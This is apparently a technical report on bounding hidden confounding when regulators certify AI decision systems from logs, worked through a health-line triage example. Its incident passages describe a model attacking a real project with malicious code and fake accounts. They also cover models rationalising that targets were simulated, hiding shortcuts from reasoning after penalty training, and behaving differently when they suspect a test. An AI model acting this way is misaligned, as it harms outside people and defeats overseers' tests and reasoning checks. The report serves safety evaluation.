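Missing inputs are more dangerous. The software may use details from last week's call, the sound of the caller's breathing or a prescription record, while the log stores only age and symptoms. The log may also shorten what the caller said. If a caller says "I can't get up the stairs any more" and the log stores "tired", the software has acted on words that the analyst will never see. The model version can also be a hidden input. If a supplier replaced the model in March, as the flu season was ending, the software's choices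 could have changed just as callers were becoming less ill.

An AI system's memory can almost entirely determine a choice it makes. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that had no part in the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but the attack did no harm.

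Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software regularly condenses the earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited this summary just before the point of the attack and let the model continue. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 added, the model still attacked in every run. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

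A log without the summaries would show the same task in both sets of runs. If each set made up half of the log, the nominal odds of an attack would be about 1.3. If U is the summary, the true odds in the runs with the extra section would be 0.14, so Λ would have to exceed 9 for those runs alone. The operator can prevent this by storing everything the model sees, including each summary, word for word.

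The experiment also shows that software has an advantage over a nurse, because researchers can change one input and see whether the choice changes. An operator could use this to estimate Λ. Privacy rules might stop the health line from keeping every recording, but it could keep the full inputs of a random sample of calls and rerun the software 100 times on each. If the software gave self-care advice about 80 of the 100 times on every call, its choices would be random draws and Λ would be close to 1. If it always gave that advice on some calls and never on others, hidden inputs would completely determine the advice. However, Λ has to hold for all calls, and a sample may miss the few in which the software detected something alarming.

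### When the same input always gives the same choice

Some operators turn off the random draws, so the same input always leads to the same choice. If U is the software's full internal state, the true propensity is then 0 or 1 for every caller. The true odds are zero or infinite, so no finite Λ satisfies Tan's inequality.

Λ is also infinite for the harmless random draws if U includes the random number, because the number determines the choice even though there is no confounding. With U defined this broadly, a regulator can't use Λ to distinguish a safe log from a dangerous one.

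One solution is a model that allows propensities of 0 or 1 for some cases, such as Cui and Li's. The other is to let U be the potential outcome, as Tan did in 2006. Tan requires only that every case has some chance of either action, given its recorded context and potential outcomes. This condition doesn't involve the internal state of the software. Λ can therefore be finite even if someone who knew every input could predict every choice, as long as some of the callers who would enter hospital after self-care advice got that advice and others got a referral.

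Determinism also makes hidden inputs easier to detect. If deterministic software treats two callers with identical records differently, something outside the record must have differed. On the health line, all 10,000 callers have the same recorded context, so hidden inputs must account for all 2,000 referrals. If the log had stored everything the software used, there would be no overlap, because each distinct input would always lead to one action. Good overlap in a deterministic system's log should therefore worry an analyst.

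### The breathless callers

Suppose the software refers every caller who sounds breathless and no one else. These callers are 20% of the class, and the log doesn't record how anyone sounds. If given self-care advice, 5 in 1,000 of the breathless callers would end up in hospital, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the others.

With U as the potential outcome, the required Λ is the ratio of these two rates, which is 5. The odds give the same answer. Of the 18 callers who would enter hospital after self-care advice, 8 got the advice and 10 got a referral, so their odds of getting it were 0.8. The nominal odds are 4, five times as high. At Λ = 5, the worst case is:

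0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 admissions per 1,000

This is exactly the rate that the new policy would produce. The software followed a fixed rule, and the bound still works.

Now suppose breathlessness is a much stronger sign of danger, and self-care advice would put 200 of every 1,000 breathless callers in hospital. The required Λ is 200, and the new policy would lead to 40.8 admissions per 1,000. The log is the same as before, because it contains no breathless caller who got self-care advice. An analyst who chose Λ = 10 as a generous bound would report a worst case of 2.8 admissions per 1,000.

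| Admissions per 1,000 breathless callers after self-care advice | Λ required | True rate per 1,000 under the new policy | Worst case at Λ = 5 | Worst case at Λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 200 | 40.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

A regulator who chose Λ = 5 would certify the policy in all four rows and be wrong in the last two. If a new policy discards the old system's hidden judgement, its certificate becomes less reliable as the quality of that judgement increases.

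At the extreme, the old system would recognise and refer every caller in danger, so the log would contain no admissions after self-care advice. Any finite Λ multiplied by a logged rate of zero is zero, so before sampling error the worst case would be zero however dangerous the new policy was. Tan's derivation excludes this situation by assuming that any outcome the advice could produce in callers who didn't get it can also occur among callers who did. An analyst can't confirm that assumption from the log.

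The bail judges in New York gave some support to a moderate Λ because most of what they noticed in court was noise. That argument is harder to make for an AI system, because developers train it to use whatever predicts the outcome. A system that hears the call will probably make good use of the caller's voice. A small Λ would be reasonable if the system's choices were no better than the recorded symptoms allow, but then the operator would have had little reason to let it hear the calls.

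### Does written reasoning fill the gap?

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act. If the software wrote "sounds breathless" before each of the 2,000 referrals, the log would include the hidden confounder. But every caller with that note would have been referred, as with a nurse who notes reasons only for referrals. Without overlap, the certificate would have to leave those callers out, though it would be accurate for the other 8,000.

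This works only if the AI system records what it acts on, and training can make it do so less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

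*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about a run in which a model's reasoning was visible to a penalty. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning seems to have caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and its model wasn't used in any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

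An operator could produce the same effect with good intentions. To protect privacy, it might train the health-line software not to write about callers' voices. The software could learn to leave out these remarks but still refer everyone who sounds breathless.

Google's percentages can illustrate what such gaps would do to a certificate. Suppose that self-care advice would put 200 in 1,000 breathless callers in hospital, and that the software gives no written reason for some of its 2,000 referrals. The regulator excludes every caller with a written reason and certifies the policy for the rest at Λ = 10:

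| Referrals without a written reason | Callers covered | Worst case per 1,000 at Λ = 10 | True rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 2.8 | 40.8 |
| 36.4% | 8,728 | 1.8 | 17.6 |
| 11.2% | 8,224 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| None | 8,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The regulator refuses the policy when there are no written reasons, because the worst case is above the ceiling. Adding written reasons for most of the referrals brings the worst case below the ceiling, so the regulator approves the policy even though it is still far above the ceiling. The written reasons reduce the number of confounded calls, but the remaining ones are as badly confounded as before, and the required Λ is still 200. Partial written reasons are therefore useful only if the regulator still treats the remaining calls as confounded.

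Even when a model writes down its reasons, they can be misleading. In the simulated replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, models wrote something about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did justify its attack, it often argued that the maintainer wasn't real. It pointed, for example, to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

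An analyst who believed those reasons would record "target is simulated" as the basis for the choice and adjust for it. But if the drive to finish the task produced both the attack and the reason, the adjustment would miss the real cause. Researchers at Anthropic treat reasoning transcripts cautiously because the transcripts may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues admit they have no clear way to verify what the models wrote, but consider the reasoning crucial to understanding the incident.

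Rerunning the software with altered inputs is a more reliable way to estimate Λ than reading its reasons or asking it for them. After about four added pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it still attacked when the researchers let it continue. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

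### One label for different actions

So far, "self-care advice" has meant a single action. But an AI system may also book a follow-up call, message the caller's doctor, or explain which symptoms require an ambulance. If it does these things for only some callers and the log records just "self-care advice", the label covers several hidden versions of the action.

This undermines the definition of the potential outcome, because Y(self-care) has no single value if the outcome depends on which version of the advice the caller gets. Statisticians call the missing assumption consistency. It requires that an action have no hidden versions and that the outcome be the same whether the action arises naturally or someone imposes it.

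Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, developed a method for cases where this premise is doubtful. They distinguish versions of a treatment from covariates with an example from surgery, in which a patient's genes are a covariate and the surgeon's skill is a version of the treatment. Their main example uses invented golf scores on a short hole. Golfers who used a putter for their second shot finished in two shots 10% of the time, and those who used an iron did so 1% of the time. Better golfers putt more often on their second shot, and golfers mostly putt when the first shot has already put the ball on the green, so the difference doesn't show that everyone should putt.

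The method deals with these two explanations in separate steps:

1. Allow for differences between golfers. The analyst limits how much golfers vary in their chance of putting and in their chance of a good score, then uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest average difference, L and U, between a golfer's chances when putting and when using an iron. (This U is an upper limit, not a hidden confounder.)
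2. Allow for hidden versions. The analyst chooses a value K for the bias they cause. The true effect of the club then lies between L − K and U − K.

For a single golfer, K is defined as:

K = [ chance of a good score when putting naturally − chance if made to putt ] − [ chance when using an iron naturally − chance if made to use an iron ]

The analyst averages this over all golfers. If golfers naturally putt only when the ball is on the green, forcing them to putt from anywhere would lower their chances, so K is positive.

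With the limits Knaeble and colleagues assume, L is 0.05 and U is 0.43, so differences between golfers can't account for the whole association. But Knaeble and colleagues consider a K of 0.05 or more plausible. The lower end of the range then reaches zero, and the position of the ball may explain the whole association.

They reason the same way about a survey of 6,605 people, in which hard drug use was 11.4 times as common among people who used marijuana. They use studies of identical twins to set limits of 0.15 and 0.52 on the difference in the chance of hard drug use. They consider a K of 0.15 or more plausible because events after conception, such as alcohol use, might lead to both marijuana and hard drug use.

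In both examples, the values of K they call plausible start exactly where the finding stops holding, and they don't derive those values from data. K therefore has the same weakness as Λ, since someone has to judge how large it might be. Its advantage is that it makes people discuss a bias Λ leaves out.

Randomisation doesn't remove this bias. In a trial of a Covid-19 vaccine with 43,448 participants, 162 unvaccinated people and 8 vaccinated people caught the disease. Random assignment removes the differences between people, so L equals U. Knaeble and colleagues accept a K of about zero because neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had received the vaccine. If participants had known, vaccinated people might have washed their hands less and unvaccinated people more, and K could have been large enough to hide the whole benefit. (They cite data from an unblinded study in support,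 but that study tested a different vaccine.)

On the health line, suppose the referrals were completely random, so that Λ is 1. The software also booked a follow-up call for 6,000 of the 8,000 callers who got self-care advice, and chose them at random too:

| What the caller got | Callers | Entered hospital | Admissions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care advice with a follow-up call | 6,000 | 3 | 0.5 |
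| Self-care advice alone | 2,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| All callers with the label "self-care advice" | 8,000 | 8 | 1.0 |

The operator's new software gives everyone self-care advice but doesn't book follow-up calls. It would lead to 2.5 admissions per 1,000, which is above the ceiling. But the weighted estimate is 1 per 1,000 and the correct value of Λ is 1, so a correct analysis of hidden confounding would still certify the software.

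A larger Λ would fix this only by chance. Λ limits how much the referred callers may differ from the callers who got self-care advice, whose outcomes the analysis treats as known. Under the new software, those outcomes change too. Even Manski's bounds, which assume nothing about confounding, rely on the logged outcomes. If the new advice put 300 callers per 1,000 in hospital, that rate would exceed Manski's upper bound of 200.8.

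Knaeble and colleagues work with the difference between two treatments, but a ceiling concerns the harm rate of a single one, so only the half of K that concerns self-care advice matters here. The regulator would ask how much more harmful the new versions of the advice could be, on average over all callers, than the mixture in the log, and add that amount to the worst case. At Λ = 2 the worst case is 1.2 per 1,000, so the policy reaches the ceiling if the new versions add 0.8. In this example they add 1.5, which raises the worst case to 2.7.

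The better solution is to log the further steps and label each version separately. The analyst can then study self-care advice without a follow-up call directly, and the estimate of 2.5 per 1,000 is correct. However, this reduces overlap, because only 20% of the 10,000 callers got that version. The worst case at Λ = 2 is therefore 4.5 per 1,000, and the bound becomes far more sensitive to any remaining hidden confounding.

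An action can have a huge number of versions when an agent works through a long task. The test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real project was one of 43 runs of a challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A log that stored only "attempted the challenge" and whether the model found the data would give all 43 runs the same action label.

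An unlogged step can also be a hidden confounder. The golfer's first shot influences both the choice of club and the score. Similarly, software might look up a caller's prescriptions, recommend self-care because of what it finds, and then tailor its advice to those drugs. Logging the lookup and its result deals with both problems.

### A system that behaves differently in a test

Suppose the operator no longer wants to give everyone self-care advice and asks the regulator to certify the software's own choices. In a supervised pilot with 10,000 callers, 14 enter hospital, 8 after self-care advice and 6 after a referral, which is a rate of 1.4 per 1,000. The analyst doesn't need any weights, because the logged policy is the one the operator wants to use, and hidden confounding can't bias a simple count.

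But the software may detect that it is in a pilot, for example because its instructions mention a supervisor, and stop referring anyone once the pilot ends. If its callers are as ill as the original nurse's, the rate will then rise to about 2.3 per 1,000.

Λ limits only the choices in the log, so no value of Λ covers a change in how the software chooses when it believes nobody is watching. If the log mixed pilot calls with ordinary ones, that belief would be another missing input, and Λ could allow for it. But a log made up entirely of pilot calls contains no choices that the software made while holding that belief.

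The best recent evidence that this could happen comes from a large simulated evaluation by Järviniemi and colleagues, who gave eight models 100 cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models did much better, with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

However, the later models also suspected much more often that the challenge was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect their limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models could be safer, or they could be better at recognising this kind of test, and the researchers can't separate the two explanations. A count of zero from the evaluation therefore can't certify that the newer models wouldn't attack in ordinary use, although this doesn't prove that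 they would.

AISI had the same difficulty in an earlier evaluation. Two of the Anthropic models it tested, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

An AI system can also behave worse in a test than in ordinary use if it believes that the test isn't real. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the simulated runs, and in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed that the targets were real. But some models write that they are in a simulation when they are in real use, and Mythos 5 attacked a real person while insisting that the person was simulated. Regulators therefore can't discount bad behaviour just because the system thought nothing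 was at stake.

Practical obstacles, as well as beliefs, can make a test describe a different policy. GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, never tried to deliver malicious code in the evaluation. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as difficulty opening an account, and seldom the harm to others. It might not hold back in a setting with fewer obstacles.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by certifying a rule that ordinary code enforces. If the code gives self-care advice to a whole class of callers, the software can't change who gets the advice, although it may still change what the advice contains. When the software makes the choice itself, the certificate needs a separate limit on how far the software's behaviour may change after the pilot. Each changed choice adds at most one admission. The pilot had 14 admissions per 10,000 calls and the ceiling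 is 20, so the operator would stay within the ceiling if the software changed no more than six choices per 10,000 calls. A pilot can't establish that, but a random sample of live calls could help, provided the software can't distinguish sampled calls from the rest.

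## Does the bound survive a long sequence of decisions?

The bounds so far cover one decision per case. An AI agent that repairs software or books a trip may take dozens of steps in a single task. If the same hidden information influences many of those steps, the small biases at each step multiply.

### One hidden coin, many decisions

Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the actions do nothing. At the start of each episode (one complete sequence of decisions), someone tosses a fair coin, and the log leaves out the result. The outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever happens afterwards. At each of T steps, the logging policy either acts or waits, and it acts slightly more often if the coin came up heads:

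P(act | heads) = √Γ / (1 + √Γ)

P(act | tails) = 1 / (1 + √Γ)

The odds of acting differ by a factor of Γ, Rosenbaum's limit. If Γ = 1.5, the policy acts 55% of the time after heads and 45% after tails.

Every policy has a true value of 0.5, because the actions make no difference. To evaluate the policy "always act", the analyst can use only the episodes in which the logging policy acted at every step. The probability of such an episode is ½ × [√Γ/(1 + √Γ)]ᵀ with heads and ½ × [1/(1 + √Γ)]ᵀ with tails. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of Γ^(T/2), so the estimate is:

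estimated value of "always act" = Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2))

With Γ = 1.5 and ten steps, the ratio is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 and the estimate is 7.6/8.6 ≈ 0.88. Weighting can't correct the estimate because every episode that matches the policy gets the same weight.

| Steps | Estimate if Γ = 1.1 | Estimate if Γ = 1.5 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
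| 20 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.92 | over 0.99 | 0.5 |

The bias grows this fast because one coin influences every step. If someone tossed a new coin at each step and the outcome were the average of all the coins, the estimate at Γ = 1.5 would be 0.55 for any number of steps.

### Ten days on the health line

Suppose the AI system on the health line now phones each caller daily for ten days. Each day it either repeats the self-care advice or refers the caller to a doctor, and a referral ends the calls. It refers about a fifth of the remaining callers each day. Of those who get self-care advice on all ten days, 1 in 1,000 enters hospital in the following week. The operator proposes to refer nobody. The ceiling is still 2 per 1,000.

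The earlier formula for a rare harm now applies once per day, starting from the last. Callers referred on the tenth day could have had up to Λ times the admission rate of those who finished. The rate for everyone who reached the tenth day is therefore at most 0.8 + 0.2Λ times the logged rate. Repeating this for the ninth day multiplies the limit by the same factor again, and so on back to the first:

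worst-case harm rate = p × (0.8 + 0.2Λ)ᵀ

| Days | Worst case per 1,000 at Λ = 2 | Breakdown value | Callers in 10,000 with self-care advice every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3,277 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 1,074 |
| 20 | 38 | 1.2 | 115 |

Every row has the same logged admission rate, but the daily confounding that the conclusion can withstand falls from a factor of 6 to almost nothing.

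Quite ordinary confounding can produce the worst case of 6.2, so it isn't just an artefact of multiplying pessimistic assumptions. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 callers are frail, but the log doesn't record this. Each day, among callers who have had only self-care advice so far, the system gives that advice to two thirds of the frail callers and four fifths of the others. Those are odds of 2 and 4, so a daily Λ of 2 is enough to cover this confounding. After ten days, only about 35 frail callers and about 10,520 others have had self-care advice throughout. If ten days of self-care advice would put 30% of frail callers in hospital and none of the others, the log shows about 10 admissions among these 10,555 people, or 1 per 1,000. Under the new policy, 600 of the 100,000 callers would enter hospital, or 6 per 1,000.

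### Confounding at one known step

Namkoong and colleagues respond by allowing hidden confounding at only one step, which the analyst must name. They think this is realistic when an expert makes the first decision partly on unrecorded impressions and everyone then follows a standard protocol. In their sepsis example, only the decision about antibiotics on arrival would be confounded, because later treatment follows recorded vital signs and laboratory results.

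Their method finds the worst case by fitting an ordinary prediction model with a lopsided penalty. Higher outcomes are better here, so the worst case is the lowest possible value:

1. Multiply each logged outcome by the usual weights for the steps after the confounded one.
2. Take the cases that got a particular action at the confounded step, and predict their weighted outcomes from the recorded history. If an outcome falls below its prediction, multiply the squared error by Γ. (The fit also weights each case by its inverse propensity.)
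3. Use these predictions for the cases that got a different action at that step, and the logged outcomes for the rest.
4. Apply the weights for the earlier steps and average the results.

The penalty lowers the predictions. If half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, the best prediction is 1/(1 + Γ), which is 0.5 at Γ = 1 and 0.2 at Γ = 4. This prediction is also the lowest average that Rosenbaum's limit allows for the missing outcomes.

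The method needs one prediction model for each possible action at the confounded step. In the sepsis test, which has eight treatment combinations and five steps, that means eight models. Bounding every sequence of later actions separately would take 32,768 models, which is impractical.

That test used a simulator in which patients die, leave hospital or reach the end of the five steps. Namkoong and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The true Γ was 5, and their bounds correctly showed that antibiotics were better up to a breakdown value of 5.6. A naive bound, which multiplies or divides each outcome by Γ, stopped being conclusive at 1.75, far below the true level of confounding.

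The second simulation concerned children with autism who speak very little. It compared an adaptive policy, which starts with language therapy and adds a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who respond slowly, with a policy that uses the device from the beginning. The first decision was random, but clinicians could base the second on unrecorded impressions. In one version, with a true Γ of 2, the adaptive policy was worse but standard evaluation rated it higher. The new bounds showed that confounding of that size could explain its apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive policy was better, and the new method could confirm this up to Γ = 4.2. With no confounding in the data, the breakdown values were 2.78 for the new method and 1.32 for the naive one.

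Both simulations confounded only the named step. Allowing for even two to five confounded steps makes the optimisation problem much harder, and Namkoong and colleagues leave that problem open. They also found that overlap becomes a problem beyond about ten steps. On the health line, a log of 10,000 callers would contain about 1,074 who were given self-care advice on all ten days, with about one admission among them, which is too few for a precise estimate at any value of Γ.

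### Hidden factors that start afresh at each step

Other researchers allow confounding at every step but restrict how the hidden factor behaves over time. The main distinction, which Bruns-Smith (2022) draws in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, is between hidden factors that are unrelated from one step to the next and those that persist. When a central bank adjusts interest rates after oil shocks, the hidden factors may be unrelated from one quarter to the next, whereas a patient's social circumstances hardly change between hospital visits.

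If the hidden factor is memoryless, meaning that it starts afresh at each step, the recorded states form a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The analyst can then work backwards from the last step, finding at each step the worst distribution of next states that Λ allows. Biases from different steps still accumulate, but the analyst doesn't have to assume that a single hidden fact causes them all.

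This assumption can make the bound much tighter. Bruns-Smith compared the resulting bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues, who don't make the assumption, on problems where only the first step was confounded. In one 16-state grid, the logging policy was worth −0.50, and the new policy's estimated value was −0.36 when confounding was ignored. The lower bound for the new policy was −0.41 with the assumption and −2.39 without it, so only the bound with the assumption showed an improvement over the logging policy. Some of the gap arises because the two methods limit confounding differently, but the bound without the assumption remained unusable on this problem when both methods used the same numerical limit.

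Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, extend this approach to large, continuous state spaces. In a simple model with normally distributed states, they show how the limit on the gap between the worst case and the unconfounded value grows with the number of steps:

- If the influence of the current state on later ones fades, the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps.
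- If the influence persists undiminished, the limit grows with the square of that number.
- If the influence gets stronger over time, the limit grows exponentially.

In all three cases it grows only with the logarithm of Λ, so the length of the task can matter more than the strength of the confounding.

Estimating the worst case also gets harder as Λ rises. In a four-step simulation, the average squared error of the estimate rose from 0.29 at Λ = 1 to 2.69 at Λ = 15. Without a correction for errors in an intermediate quantile estimate, the average squared error reached 433.

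Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove that some uncertainty is unavoidable even for memoryless factors. If Λ is slightly above 1, by an amount of order ε, two processes can produce identical logs over H steps while the total reward of the same new policy differs by 2εH. They also show that the error of several standard methods is at most of order εH². (Rewards in their model can't exceed 1 per step, which rules out exponential growth.)

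Tan's limit on action odds gives a sharp bound in these problems when there are two actions, but the bound can be loose with more. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by limiting the probabilities of the next state instead. Each probability must be between 1/Λ and Λ times the one in the log. Their bounds are sharp for any number of actions and come with confidence intervals. If the analyst estimates some intermediate quantities badly, the bounds become wider but remain valid.

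This Λ differs in meaning from Tan's because it also covers changes in the environment after the log ends. On the original health line, with one decision per caller, Λ = 2 would double the admission rate for everyone, giving a worst case of 2 per 1,000 instead of 1.2. That could suit an operator who worries about both hidden confounding and a bad flu season. But Bennett and colleagues also assume that the hidden factors are drawn anew and independently at each step.

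The frail callers violate this assumption. An analyst who treated frailty as memoryless would apply the factor 0.8 + 0.2Λ only on the tenth day, because the earlier decisions don't change the record of a caller who keeps getting self-care advice. At Λ = 2, the analyst's worst case would be 1.2 per 1,000, but the true rate is 6.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that if the assumption holds, earlier states and actions shouldn't help predict the next state once the analyst knows the current recorded state and action. An agent's operator should test this, but passing the test proves little. On the health line, everyone still receiving calls has the same recorded history, so the test would pass even if the assumption were false.

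### Hidden factors that persist

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, study processes that run indefinitely. They avoid multiplying weights over a whole sequence by comparing how often each recorded state occurs in the long run under the two policies. They derive sharp bounds on the average reward per step under Tan's limit. In a small random walk with a true value of 1.5, the bounds at Λ = 3 contained that value under every set of movement probabilities they tried. The exact calculation is practical only for small state spaces, so they also provide an approximate one.

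They also call their assumption "memoryless", but intend it to cover both a factor that is fixed for each person and one that is redrawn each time. It excludes factors that past actions influence. Formally, among cases in the same recorded state, the hidden factor must be equally common under both policies. A fixed factor can easily violate this condition. For example, frail callers make up 0.3% of those who got self-care advice on all ten days in the log, but they would make up 2% under the new policy. Bruns-Smith classifies fixed factors as a separate and much harder problem, in which the recorded states no longer form a Markov decision process.

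Kausik and colleagues show that methods designed for memoryless factors can fail badly when a hidden factor persists. In one of their examples, the logging policy does not depend on the hidden factor, so Λ is 1. The true value of the new policy grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the estimate from fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that works backwards from step to step, grows only with the logarithm of that number. The method relies on the latest recorded state being a full summary of the past, which it isn't when a hidden factor persists. Bruns-Smith notes that weighting complete sequences still works when Λ is 1, although it requires far more overlap.

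A long sequence can also help, because a hidden factor that never changes affects the data at every step. Kausik and colleagues use these repeated effects to sort episodes into groups that seem to share the same hidden factor. They then evaluate the policy within each group and average the results, weighted by group size. With enough data, this gives the correct value without any Λ, provided that the episodes are long and the groups respond differently in some state that all of them visit often. In a sepsis simulation with 60 steps, they hid which patients had diabetes, and hid glucose levels from the sorting step to make it harder. Their method clearly outperformed evaluation that ignored the hidden factor.

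### Which assumption fits an AI agent?

An agent's hidden state usually persists, and the agent's own actions change it. In the replays of Mythos 5's attack, the model's behaviour depended heavily on a summary of its earlier work. If the log omitted such a summary, the hidden factor would carry over between steps, change during the task, and depend on past actions. This would violate the assumptions of Bruns-Smith and Zhou and of Bennett and colleagues, the broader condition of Kallus and Zhou, and the grouping method's requirement that the hidden factor stay fixed.

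Confounding is simpler for some agents. A user's undisclosed level of expertise may stay the same throughout a task, so an operator with long logs could try the grouping method. Confounding may be limited to one known step if an agent reads an unlogged document, chooses a plan because of it, and then follows the plan using only logged information. But if the agent keeps the document in memory and consults it again, every later step may be confounded too.

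The cautious choice for an agent with unlogged memory is the bound that allows one hidden fact to influence every step. As the health line's figures show, that bound can rarely certify anything after ten or twenty steps unless Λ is very close to 1.

The operator can do better by logging everything the agent reads at each step, including its summaries, so that Λ is 1 throughout. A hidden factor such as the user's mood may still persist and affect later outcomes, so the analyst should weight the whole recorded history instead of assuming the latest state is enough. Together, these steps remove the confounding but leave the problem of overlap.

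### Treating the whole task as one decision

An analyst can avoid multiplying a limit across steps by treating the whole sequence as a single decision. On the health line, the action would be "self-care advice on all ten days" and the alternative a referral on at least one day. The one-decision formula then applies, with a nominal propensity of about 0.11. At Λ = 2, the worst case is about 1.9 per 1,000, just below the ceiling.

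With the frail callers, however, that certificate would be wrong, because Λ now has to cover ten days of selection at once. Callers who were referred at some point would have had 6.7 times the admission rate of those who never were. The daily limit of 2 has become a limit of 6.7 for the whole task, so the assumed value of Λ has to include the compounding that the calculation previously added.

The compounding disappears only if hidden information influenced a single choice that governs the whole task. Suppose a dispatcher decides at the start whether an AI agent or a person handles each task. The agent handled 8,000 of 10,000 similar tasks, and 8 of those ended in harm. The operator now wants the agent to handle all of them. The action is "give the task to this agent", and everything the agent does afterwards is part of the outcome. The worst case at Λ = 2 is therefore 1.2 harms per 1,000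 tasks, and the breakdown value is 6, whether the agent takes five steps or five hundred. The operator doesn't need to know what the agent remembered during each task, as long as the same agent will handle future tasks with the same tools and instructions.

The drawback is that the log has no overlap for any other agent. A new version hasn't handled any of the logged tasks, so its results are missing for all 10,000. Analyzing individual steps instead would recover few of them. If the old version matched the new version's choice 90% of the time at each step, the two would agree throughout a 50-step task only about 0.5% of the time, leaving about 50 usable tasks in 10,000. The operator would have to run the new version on some tasks first, and could then assign those tasks at random, which would make Λ unnecessary.

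## Can the bound cover rare harms and harms not yet seen?

Most harms that worry a safety regulator are rare, and the marginal sensitivity model at first seems well suited to them. Its worst case is the logged harm rate multiplied by a factor that depends on Λ and on the share of cases that got the action, so a tiny logged rate gives a tiny worst case. If 80% of callers got self-care advice and 1 in a million of those callers died, the worst case at Λ = 10 is 2.8 deaths per million. Manski's upper bound for the same log is about 200,000 per million.

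However, the result then depends on a handful of events, and the method breaks down when the log contains none.

### Eight admissions are very few

The health line's log has 8 admissions among 8,000 self-care calls, or 1 per 1,000. The true rate could be well above this if the log has so few admissions by luck. To allow for this, an analyst can use the one-sided 95% upper limit, which is the highest rate that would still produce 8 or fewer admissions at least 5% of the time. Here the limit is about 14.4 admissions in 8,000 calls, or 1.8 per 1,000.

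With this limit in place of the logged rate, the worst case at Λ = 2 rises from 1.2 to 2.2 per 1,000, which is above the ceiling of 2. The breakdown value falls from 6 to:

(2/1.804 − 0.8) / 0.2 ≈ 1.5

A longer log with the same admission rate recovers most of the loss:

| Self-care calls | Admissions | Upper limit per 1,000 | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | 2.3 | None, because the policy fails even at Λ = 1 |
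| 8,000 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 80,000 | 80 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 800,000 | 800 | 1.06 | 5.4 |

Zhao and colleagues use the bootstrap to account for sampling error, but it understates that error with so few events. If an analyst resamples the health line's log many times, the 95th percentile of the admission count is 13, which gives an upper limit of 1.6 per 1,000 and a breakdown value of about 2.2. If the log had no admissions, every resampled log would have none either, and the bootstrap would show no uncertainty.

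### A log with no harm in it

Suppose none of the 8,000 callers who got self-care advice had entered hospital. Ignoring sampling error, the worst case is then zero at every finite Λ. The 95% upper limit is about 3 admissions in 8,000 calls, or 0.37 per 1,000, and the breakdown value is about 23. By this measure, the log with no admissions is far better evidence of safety than the log with eight admissions, whose breakdown value was 1.5.

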